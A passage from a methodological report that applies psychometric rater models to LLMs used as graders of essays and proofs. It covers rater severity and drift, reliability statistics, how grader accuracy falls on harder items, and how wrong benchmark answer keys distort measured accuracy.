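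Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 to 3. The judges had trained thoroughly, yet their severities ranged from 0.51 to −0.35 logits, with standard errors of about 0.1. The odds of getting a 3 instead of a 2 were therefore about 2.4 times as high with the most lenient judge as with the most severe. One candidate with 25 points out of 45 had practically the same estimated ability as another with 33, because harsher judges had rated the first.

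The model also gives each judge a fit statistic. For every score, the software squares the gap between the score and the model's prediction, then compares the result with the variance the model predicts. A judge who behaves as predicted averages about 1. Judge M averaged 1.33, about a third more variation than predicted, while Judge G averaged 0.78, meaning the scores were too predictable. Severity and fit estimates both depend on the details of the model. When Linacre and colleagues let step heights vary by judge, Judge A's severity rose from 0.51 to 0.90 and fit rose from 0.85 to 1.01.

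Raters differ in more than severity. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, also cover central tendency (overusing the middle of the scale), randomness, halo (letting a general impression colour every sub-score), and severity that varies between groups of examinees. The basic model assumes that most of these effects are absent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it treats all raters as equally consistent, and offer a version that also allows for fatigue and the influence of what the rater scored just before.

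Another assumption matters more for the panel. According to *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025), the model assumes that every rater, however harsh, is more likely to pass a better examinee than a worse one. A grader who prefers a fluent proof with a hidden flaw to a clumsy correct one breaks this assumption. If most of the panel shares that preference, the model will estimate that the fluent proof is better.

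### Why a shared error is invisible

The table below gives two sets of invented parameters for the same two graders and two proofs. The second set adds 2 to every severity and every quality.

| Proof | Quality | A accepts (severity 0.5) | B accepts (severity −0.5) | Quality plus 2 | A accepts (severity 2.5) | B accepts (severity 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 82% | 3 | 62% | 82% |
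| 2 | −1 | 18% | 38% | 1 | 18% | 38% |

The two versions make identical predictions, so no set of verdicts can show whether average graders are reading average proofs or harsh graders are reading good ones. Software usually chooses between the two versions by setting the average severity to 0. A severity of 0 therefore means only that a grader is typical of this panel, and every grader on the panel could still be too lenient.

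Errors that graders share about a single proof can also go undetected, but in a different way. Suppose nine of ten graders miss the same flaw and accept a proof, and the model gives each grader a 90% chance of accepting it. For the tenth grader, who spotted the flaw, the squared gap between the actual and predicted grade is 0.81. Dividing that by the expected variance of 0.09 gives a ratio of 9, compared with about 0.11 for each of the others. The only grader who was right therefore has by far the worst fit on this proof. Misfit is a good reason to recheck a grader's work, but dropping graders for it automatically would be unwise.

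### Scoring the raters against experts

In 1996, the psychometrician George Engelhard proposed a way to measure accuracy with nearly the same mathematics. An expert panel first scores a set of benchmark essays, and its scores serve as the key. Ordinary raters then score the same essays as examinees, and a score is correct if it matches the experts'. The model becomes

ln(P_match / P_mismatch) = accuracy of the rater − difficulty of the benchmark

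Engelhard found that raters differed in accuracy, and that some benchmarks were easier to score accurately than others.

The zero of this scale is also arbitrary, but that does no harm here, because shifting it doesn't change the chance of a match, which is what the panel wants to know. In the severity model, shifting the zero doesn't change the chance of acceptance, but that chance is compatible with any level of accuracy.

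Severity and accuracy can come apart completely, as these invented scores out of 7 show.

| Benchmark proof | Experts | Grader D | Grader E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Exact matches | | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Grader D is as severe as the experts on average but never agrees with them, because D avoids both ends of the scale. Grader E appears more lenient than the experts only because E badly misjudged one proof. Subtracting 0.75 from all of E's scores to correct for severity would make three correct scores wrong.

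Engelhard's method is the one that answers the panel's question, but it works only where experts can supply the scores.

The hierarchical rater model, which Richard Patz, Brian Junker and their co-workers published in 2002, deals with a different weakness of the many-facet model. If ten raters read one essay, the many-facet model counts their scores as ten separate pieces of evidence about the pupil. With enough raters, it would appear to measure a pupil's writing ability almost perfectly from a single essay. Patz and co-workers split the process into two stages. The pupil's ability first determines the chance of each possible "ideal rating" for the essay. Each rater's score then scatters around the ideal rating, with a bias and a spread of the rater's own:

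P(score k) is proportional to exp(−(k − ideal − bias)² / (2 × spread²))

If an essay's ideal rating is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a rater with a bias of −1 and a spread of 0.5 awards a 2 about 79% of the time and a 3 about 11% of the time. A second rater with no bias and a spread of 1 would award a 3 more often but be less consistent. The model estimates severity and consistency separately. It also treats extra raters as adding information about the essay but only limited information about its author. For the panel, that would prevent ten readings of one proof from counting as ten tests of the LLM that wrote it.

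The model infers the ideal rating from the raters' own scores, so it is not an independent answer key. If every rater scores one point too high, a model with unbiased raters and ideal ratings one point higher fits the scores about as well, except near the ends of the scale. Analysts usually assume beforehand that rater biases centre on zero, which favours the explanation with no shared bias.

### Linking graders through shared work

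Severity estimates are comparable only if the graders have some work in common, directly or through other graders. Psychometricians call data without these links disconnected. Suppose mathematicians grade only research proofs and accept 40% of them, while LLMs grade only school proofs and accept 70%. The mathematicians may be harsher, or the research proofs may be worse. Adding 1 to the severity of each mathematician and to the quality of each research proof would not change a rater model's predictions, so the verdicts fit both explanations equally well.

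Graders can be connected without everyone grading everything. In the histotechnology exam, only one judge scored each of a candidate's 15 tasks. The board divided the tasks into three groups of five, sent each group to a different judge, and varied the combinations of judges between candidates. This connected every judge to every other through a network of shared candidates.

When only a few scores connect two groups of graders, comparisons between the groups are risky because they all depend on those scores. Suppose both groups score some of the same proofs out of 7, and the gap between their average scores varies from proof to proof with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The estimated difference in severity then has a standard error of 1.5 points with one shared proof, about 0.5 with ten, and 0.15 with 100.

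Linking graders' severities doesn't require an answer key, so the shared proofs can be ungradable. This is an advantage over ordinary test linking, where the panel must be able to mark every verdict on the anchor items right or wrong. The panel could put all its graders and proofs, including research proofs, on one scale, but that scale would measure how good the proofs look to this panel.

Agencies also use old work to keep scoring standards steady. Raters study anchor papers before scoring begins, and supervisors can add more of them during scoring to check whether any rater has moved away from the standard. When a question returns in a later year, agencies use trend scoring to check the whole group of raters. The new raters rescore a sample of the old papers without seeing the original scores, and the difference between the two sets of scores measures rater drift.

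Suppose a set of old essays originally averaged 3.2 but averages 3.0 when new raters score it. The new raters are 0.2 points stricter. If this year's pupils average 3.1, their average by the old standard is 3.3, so an apparent decline of 0.1 is really a gain of 0.1. Trend scoring treats the original scores as the reference, whether or not they were right. If the old raters overlooked a common mistake and the new ones catch it, adjusting the new scores to the old standard will restore the old leniency.

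*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to human judgements that OpenAI had collected to compare methods of summarising news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries by 19 models and baselines on four seven-point scales. Three raters tended to be lenient and three severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of any model. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

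Raw averages can clearly mislead when different raters score different work, but the need to correct the old ranking is more certain than the new ranking itself. Many summaries had only one rater. Where two raters scored the same summary, their weighted agreement was between 0.31 and 0.50 (1 is perfect). Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each summariser separately, because they could not estimate a joint version, so each summariser's scale has its own zero. The data include no answer key for checking whether the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth.

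### Severity and drift in AI graders

LLMs allow a much more complete study, since every grader can score every piece of work several times. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

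On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient LLM averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. The LLMs' correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so a grader's correlation would not have shown how harsh it was. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest LLM averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between the two trained human raters.

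Drift was also large. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five.

| Change of model | Shift in the average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' writing scores would have fallen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation with no change in the essays. Trend scoring, which rescores the same essays with both versions, can detect such shifts. With 20 essays, it would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, though the smallest shift would need about 100 essays. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so a panel may not be able to run the old grader again.

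Correcting severity helps less than one might hope. With 100 human-scored essays to estimate each LLM's average offset, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one severe LLM had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter. Averaging repeated scores from one LLM made them more stable but did not bring them up to the accuracy of a second trained human on most of the essay sets. (The ENEM reference scores come from online correction services, so some of the remaining error may be theirs.)

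An offset may not carry over to other work either. On two of the four English essay sets, the LLMs were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A panel that measured severity on school proofs would have to check whether the same correction suited olympiad proofs, and it couldn't do so for proofs too hard to grade.

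Sunkavalli's results on halo show how comparisons between studies can mislead. The planned analysis suggested that LLMs showed at least as much halo as trained humans, but the essays and marking schemes differed between the two groups. When LLMs and humans scored the same traits on the same essays, no LLM showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the LLMs' halo.

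Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied nine LLMs labelling hate speech. They first built a scale from human ratings, then held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed while they estimated the LLMs' severities. All nine LLMs flagged comments more readily than the median human did. Relative to their overall severity, the LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more freely but were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide, a difference that a single severity figure would hide. Severity also depended on the order of the questions. Reversing it made four of the less capable LLMs significantly less likely to give the more hateful rating, and almost halved the odds for one of them.

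Graders can agree about quality while disagreeing about which cases are hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet model separately to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 summaries. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the ratings differed from the model's predictions, which they called "residual hardness". Between three human experts and the seven larger LLMs, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but only 0.09 for residual hardness. LLM ratings were most erratic on factual consistency, while humans had more trouble with coherence.

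Residual hardness measures how unpredictable ratings are, which differs from how likely they are to be wrong. Still, the result casts doubt on using one scale of grading difficulty for both LLMs and mathematicians. If the two groups find different proofs hard to grade, a difficulty estimated from LLMs' verdicts may be little help in predicting how well a mathematician would grade a proof.

### Prompt variants as test items

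Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, ask whether a grader gives the same judgement when someone makes a trivial change to its instructions. They took seven LLMs from 2024 and 2025 and gave each of them four versions of every grading prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. The answer being graded plays the part of the examinee, and each version of the prompt is a test item. Their graded response model, an IRT model for ordered scores, is

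P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(quality − *b*_k)))

Each prompt version has its own discrimination *a* and thresholds *b*_k, where *b*_k is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not. Each answer has the same quality under all four versions. If a typo makes the grader stricter, the thresholds for that version rise.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fitted model. For prompt consistency, they measure how much estimated quality varies among answers that received the same score, then compare this variation across the four prompts. They accept a relative difference of up to 10%. For reliability, they divide the variance of the estimated qualities by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates, and accept values of 0.7 or more.

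No LLM met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o came close when it judged summaries, passing on three of the four criteria. When the LLMs judged images, reliability was high, from 0.80 to 0.96, but every LLM failed the consistency test on every task, and the correlations between their scores and human scores were near zero. A grader can therefore place images precisely on a scale that has almost nothing to do with what people mean by quality. Choi and colleagues recognise this and treat agreement with humans as a separate second stage.

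They fit each LLM separately and fix the scale by assuming that qualities average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. If an LLM scores everything a point too low, its estimated thresholds will mostly rise and its estimated qualities will change little, so comparing those qualities with the ones from human ratings is a poor way to detect overall harshness.

### When a reliability figure describes the answers

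*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether common reliability statistics measure the grader at all. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions by inserting or omitting statements from a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. On the 180 answers with readable output, it misjudged 4.72% of the points. Nearly all its mistakes were false accepts, as it credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

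The best-known of the statistics is KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures whether the items on a test tend to rank people in the same way:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − (sum of *p*(1 − *p*)) / V)

K is the number of checklist points, *p* is the share of answers credited with a given point, and V is the variance of the total scores. Each of the ten points appeared in about 55% of Zhu's answers, so the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the points is about 2.47. The true totals had a variance of about 4.67, which gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. The formula has no term for the grader's mistakes.

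KR-20 was nearly the same on Claude's verdicts (0.5223) as on the error-free ones (0.5231). Two other statistics were no better for distinguishing the two sets. The dependability index compares how far the answers' underlying scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's pass-or-fail result matches the one it would earn on a much longer checklist.

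| Statistic, with a pass mark of five points | Claude's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that match the key | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| KR-20 (uses no pass mark) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On the last two, the grader that made mistakes scored higher than the one that made none.

The near-tie on KR-20 was partly luck, because Claude's mistakes clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. If the same number of mistakes had been independent of each other, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the true difference could also be as large as 0.07 in either direction. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence because they vary the answers and the errors separately. "Spread" in the table is how much the answers differ in completeness.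 At a spread of 0, every answer has a 50% chance of containing each point, while at 0.8 that chance ranges from 10% to 90% across answers.

| Spread of the answers | KR-20, no errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

With the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on which answers are graded. A grader with 10% errors and one with 20% errors can both have a KR-20 of about 0.45 if the second grades a more varied set of answers. Zhu used one LLM and artificial answers, so the 4.72% is weak evidence about grading in general, but the argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on that figure.

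Zhu makes a related criticism of Choi and colleagues, who say that low reliability means a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Their reliability figure also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a grader's estimates have an error variance of 0.25. If the answers' estimated qualities have a variance of 1, reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 0.4, reliability is 0.4/0.65, or 0.62. The same grader would meet the 0.7 standard on the first set of answers but not on the second. Similarity among the answers probably lowered reliability in one of Choi and colleagues' own tests, where seven LLMs judged whether chatbot replies were understandable on a two-value scale. All seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. If nearly all the replies were understandable, no grader could have scored well.

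The criticism does not apply to much of Choi and colleagues' method. Comparing several LLMs with each other is fairer than holding each to a fixed standard, because they all grade the same answers. Varying the prompt also lets the researchers detect changes in the grader's behaviour that no statistic from a single prompt could reveal. Zhu accepts that, of the four most closely related papers on AI graders, theirs comes nearest to measuring the grader itself.

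A panel could run the same test on ungradable proofs, since checking whether a verdict changes with the wording of the prompt doesn't require a key. The panel should use more than a handful of wordings. When Zhu simulated a grader whose scores varied with the wording, studies with three wordings estimated that variation so imprecisely that the standard deviation of the estimates was as large as their average. A grader that passes the test may still be making the same mistake under every wording, so the panel needs proofs with a key to find its rates of false accepts and false rejects.

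## How grader accuracy falls as grading gets harder

A panel with keyed proofs of varying difficulty can measure how often a grader is right at each level. This is the most directly measurable step in going from keyed proofs to ungradable ones. The prediction for ungradable proofs extends the measured curve, so a mistake about the curve's shape at the hard end can make the prediction badly wrong.

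### Seventeen LLMs grading science answers

Cong and colleagues' study of pupils' science answers gives an example of such a curve. They tested 17 LLMs with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each LLM read a question, a reference answer and a pupil's answer, then chose one of five labels: correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or off the subject altogether. The pupils' answers came from SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity and electronics.

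Their Rasch model has an extra term for how each grader does on each question, and the fitting procedure penalises large values. For abilities and difficulties, the penalty has the same effect as assuming beforehand that each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

When Cong and colleagues compared random halves of the data, the difficulties correlated at only about 0.79 and typically differed by 0.6 units. They also simulated new verdicts from the fitted model and fitted the model again. The recovered abilities correlated with the originals at 0.998 or better, and the recovered difficulties at about 0.90, with a typical error of half a unit.

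Neither check can detect an error in the unit of the scale, because Cong and colleagues rescaled one set of estimates to match the other's mean and standard deviation before comparing them. This kind of error grows with distance from the anchors. The simulation also assumes the model is true, so it can't test whether the curve has the right shape.

They sorted the answers into fifths by estimated difficulty. In both collections, accuracy dropped from each fifth to the next harder one. The table gives the results on SciEntsBank for five of the LLMs.

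| Grader | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

OpenChat was less accurate than Qwen overall but nearly four times as accurate on the hardest fifth of the items. The Rasch model doesn't allow for this because it gives every grader a curve of the same shape. Apart from the question effects, the grader with the higher ability should be more accurate at every difficulty. A panel that chose by overall accuracy alone would pick the wrong grader for the hardest items. Fitting a separate slope for each grader would help, but it requires more hard items with answer keys.

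How quickly a grader's accuracy falls as grading gets harder seems fairly stable from one dataset to another. Across the 17 LLMs, the rate of decline on SciEntsBank correlated with the rate on Beetle at 0.84. This is encouraging for the proof panel, but both datasets contain short science answers with the same five labels. The step from olympiad proofs to research proofs is much larger than the step between these two datasets.

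On harder answers, the LLMs also more often chose "partially correct" when another label was right, and they often marked partially correct answers as correct. Random guessing would have spread the mistakes more evenly.

### Sorting and scoring with the same verdicts

Cong and colleagues used the same verdicts to decide which answers were hard and to measure accuracy on them, which exaggerates how much accuracy falls. The 17 LLMs averaged about 40% accuracy on SciEntsBank. If each LLM had a 40% chance of being right on every answer, independently of the others, no answer would be harder than any other, but some would still get fewer correct verdicts by chance. Sorting the answers by their number of correct verdicts would then make average accuracy appear to be 57% on the "easiest" fifth and 24% on the "hardest".

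The five LLMs in the table scored well below 24% on the hardest fifth of the answers, even though four of them were above average overall. Luck can't explain all of that, so the answers must differ in difficulty. But some of the measured drop in accuracy comes from sorting the answers by difficulty.

The panel can avoid this by using one set of graders to sort the proofs and a different set to measure accuracy. In the invented example, the second set would score 40% on each fifth of the proofs, which is the correct figure.

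When proofs really do differ in difficulty, using separate sets of graders makes the curve too flat instead. The fifth that the first set found hardest will include some proofs on which those graders were just unlucky, and the second set will find those easier. A split-half correlation of 0.79 means that an answer one standard deviation harder than average for one half of the graders is, on average, only 0.79 standard deviations harder for the other half. The panel could plot the curve both ways, with the same graders and with separate sets, and the true curve should lie between the two.

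### Why the hard end is poorly determined

In the Rasch model, the standard error of a proof's estimated difficulty is roughly 1/√(sum of P(1 − P)), where P is each grader's chance of grading the proof correctly and the sum runs over the graders. With 20 graders who each have a 50% chance of being right, the standard error is 0.45. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 1.0, and an error that large can change a predicted accuracy from 73% to 50%.

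If every grader misjudges a proof, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its difficulty is infinite, because a higher difficulty always makes the wrong verdicts more likely. Software returns a finite estimate only if the analyst adds a limit or a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the verdicts, about which difficulties are plausible. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the prior when 17 graders of ability 0 all misjudge the same proof. Each prior is a normal distribution centred on 0.

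| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Predicted accuracy for a grader of ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the science study) | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 26% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 15% |

The verdicts are the same in every row.

Priors can determine other parameters too. In data from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) found that the prior was determining the guessing floors of the two easiest questions. Flattening the prior moved one floor from 0.32 to 0.82. Presumably too few candidates were weak enough to need to guess on those questions. Similarly, a panel provides evidence about a grader's floor only through proofs far too hard for that grader.

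In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions to find wrong answer keys. They kept only questions with difficulties between −2 and 2 and removed those on which every generative model gave the same answer. These exclusions were sensible for finding wrong keys, but a panel that did the same would lose some of the proofs most like the ungradable ones.

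More keyed proofs wouldn't make up for having few graders. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but barely improved the estimates of the questions' difficulties. Adding models did improve the difficulty estimates.

With a small panel, the choice of fitting method can also change the scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) fitted the same verdicts from nine models in two ways. One method estimated each model's ability separately, and the other assumed the abilities came from a normal distribution. The two methods put the items in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.994. But in three of the four categories, their units differed by roughly 11%, as theory predicts for nine models. A proof three units from the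 centre on one scale would be about 2.7 units from it on the other. This difference doesn't matter for ranking proofs, but it does matter for extending a curve, which depends on distances.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of these problems. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six LLM benchmarks, simulated data under three common IRT models, and compared four fitting methods across 18,000 conditions. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood (which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities), Markov chain Monte Carlo (which samples many plausible sets of parameters), variational inference (a faster approximation), and a neural network. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when few LLMs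 were being evaluated or when abilities were not normally distributed.

A proof panel would probably have both problems. It might include a cluster of strong LLMs, a cluster of weak ones and a handful of mathematicians, which is far from a normal distribution. Human test data often violate the normality assumption too. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) fitted 504 data sets with and without assuming normality. In more than half, the two fitted distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points of cumulative probability somewhere on the scale. But human tests usually have far more respondents, which makes it practical to fit a more flexible distribution.

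Whoever runs the panel can do a smaller version of Jiang and colleagues' test. They would simulate verdicts from as many graders as the panel has, with abilities clustered as the real graders' seem to be, and check how well their software recovers the difficulties used in the simulation. They should compare the two sets of difficulties without rescaling, so that errors in the unit show up.

### Where the curve levels off

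For yes/no verdicts, accuracy might level off at one half as proofs get harder, or it might keep falling. We can hardly tell which from keyed data on easier proofs. In the invented example below, a grader has judged 100 keyed proofs at each of four difficulties. Each of the last three columns uses a curve with a different floor, with ability and slope fitted to those data.

| Grading difficulty | Observed accuracy | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.25 | Floor of 0.5 |
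|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| −1 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | no keys | 45% | 51% | 60% |
| 5 | no keys | 16% | 32% | 52% |

All three curves fit the data to the nearest percentage point, but at a difficulty of 5 their predictions range from 16% to 52%. With data from only the four easier levels, telling the outer two curves apart would take roughly 20,000 keyed proofs at each level. A much smaller number of harder proofs would be more useful. With 100 keyed proofs at a difficulty of 3, the standard error would be 5 points, compared with a gap of 15 points between the outer curves. The 16 First Proof items would give a standard error of about 12 points for any one grader, which is too large to tell the outer curves apart.

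A grader that can't follow a proof may favor one verdict over the other, so its accuracy may not level off at one half. The usual argument for a floor of one half assumes that such a grader guesses as if tossing a fair coin. Suppose instead that a grader accepts 80% of the proofs that are too hard for it, whether or not they are correct. If 3 of 16 proofs are correct, as in the First Proof set, its accuracy is 0.8 × 3/16 + 0.2 × 13/16, or 31%. If 80% of the proofs are correct, its accuracy is 68%. Because the floor depends on the share of proofs that are correct, the panel should fit one accuracy curve to correct proofs and another to flawed ones. For this grader, the first would level off at 80% and the second at 20%.

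Persuasive mistakes can push accuracy lower still. Land and Bikel used a four-parameter model, which has both a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*:

P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

They let *c* fall below chance, because a tempting wrong option can attract more models than guessing would. Fixing *c* at chance made their method worse at finding wrong answer keys than any other restriction they tried. This suggests that values of *c* below chance are common enough to matter, though wrong keys may cause some of them.

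Land and Bikel also found that accuracy fell as ability rose on 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed, a pattern that ordinary accuracy curves don't allow. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each accepted only after two experts had answered it correctly. On the 6 questions, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. Something similar could happen with proofs, if a weak grader judges a subtly flawed argument at random and a stronger one follows it far enough to be convinced. However, Land and Bikel assumed that the GPQA keys were right, and they acknowledge that the models' answers alone can't distinguish a persuasive wrong option from a wrong key.

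### How wrong keys distort the curve

Let *a* be a grader's true accuracy and *e* the share of keys that are wrong. With two possible verdicts, the grader matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 15% of the keys are wrong, a grader who is right 90% of the time will match the key only 78% of the time (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). If wrong keys become more common on harder proofs, the grader's measured accuracy can fall even though its true accuracy stays the same. The figures below are invented.

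| Proofs | Wrong keys | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 1% | 90% | 89% |
| Olympiad | 5% | 90% | 86% |
| Easier research | 15% | 90% | 78% |
| Harder research | 30% | 90% | 66% |

Wrong keys always pull measured accuracy towards one half. A grader who is right 30% of the time on very deceptive proofs would score 36% if 15% of the keys were wrong. So wrong keys make good graders look worse and can hide a fall below one half.

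If the panel knew *e*, it could reverse the formula:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

The result is sensitive to *e*, the share of keys that are wrong. A measured accuracy of 78% implies a true accuracy of 85% if *e* is 10%, and 97% if it is 20%. The result also assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of errors in the keys. With a true accuracy of 90% and 15% of keys wrong, measured accuracy would be 95% if all the grader's mistakes were on proofs with wrong keys, and 75% if none were.

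Wrong answer keys are common in some hard benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. An audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was built. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later put the error rate at 18%.

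Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a flaw only in the worked solution, so these counts don't show how many answer keys were wrong. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer they corrected, and from 33% to 43% on the full set of text questions. They used LLMs to help find and repair errors, which may have biased some of the new answers towards those LLMs tend to give, and clearer wording may have made some questions easier.

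Sorting items by how many graders get them wrong makes the problem worse, because almost any good grader will be marked wrong when the key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this with a large set of photographs that people had relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 image classifiers got "wrong", 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% of those images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would be looking for.

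Using separate graders for sorting and scoring wouldn't help here, because a wrong key makes a proof look hard to both groups. Careful human review might help. ImageNet-A is a published set of images that a classifier failed on and that people then reviewed. Guo estimated that 10% of its labels were wrong, which is no higher than the rate in the original collection.

When graders agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key should be checked, but how often it is wrong varies widely. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 LLMs 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same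 answer against the key. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of these and found the key wrong in only 23.8% and right in 65.4%. The graders' shared answer therefore can't simply replace the key.

Some questions can't be answered as written. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, including one that refers to a figure missing from the data set. No clinician has reviewed them, so nobody knows how many are faulty rather than just hard.

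Statistical screens can help the panel decide which keys to check first. Land and Bikel compare two explanations of each item, one in which very able models approach 100% accuracy and one in which they approach 0%. If the second fits better, they flag the key. With all 114 models, an LLM that weighed the arguments on each side judged 98 of the 100 most suspicious keys to be wrong. With 29 models it judged 90% wrong, and with 7 models, 71%. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a method for data with few respondents and many items. It measures how well success on one item predicts success on each of the others. An item with a wrong key tends to show weak or reversed relationships, because better graders' correct answers are marked wrong.

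If the panel rechecks only the keys that graders disagree with, it will overestimate their accuracy. Rechecking corrects the wrong keys that lowered graders' scores but leaves the wrong keys that graders agreed with. In the extreme case above, where a 90% accurate grader scores 95%, rechecking the disagreements would raise its score to 100%. The panel should also recheck a random sample of the proofs where the grader agrees with the key.

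### Humans and LLMs find different cases hard

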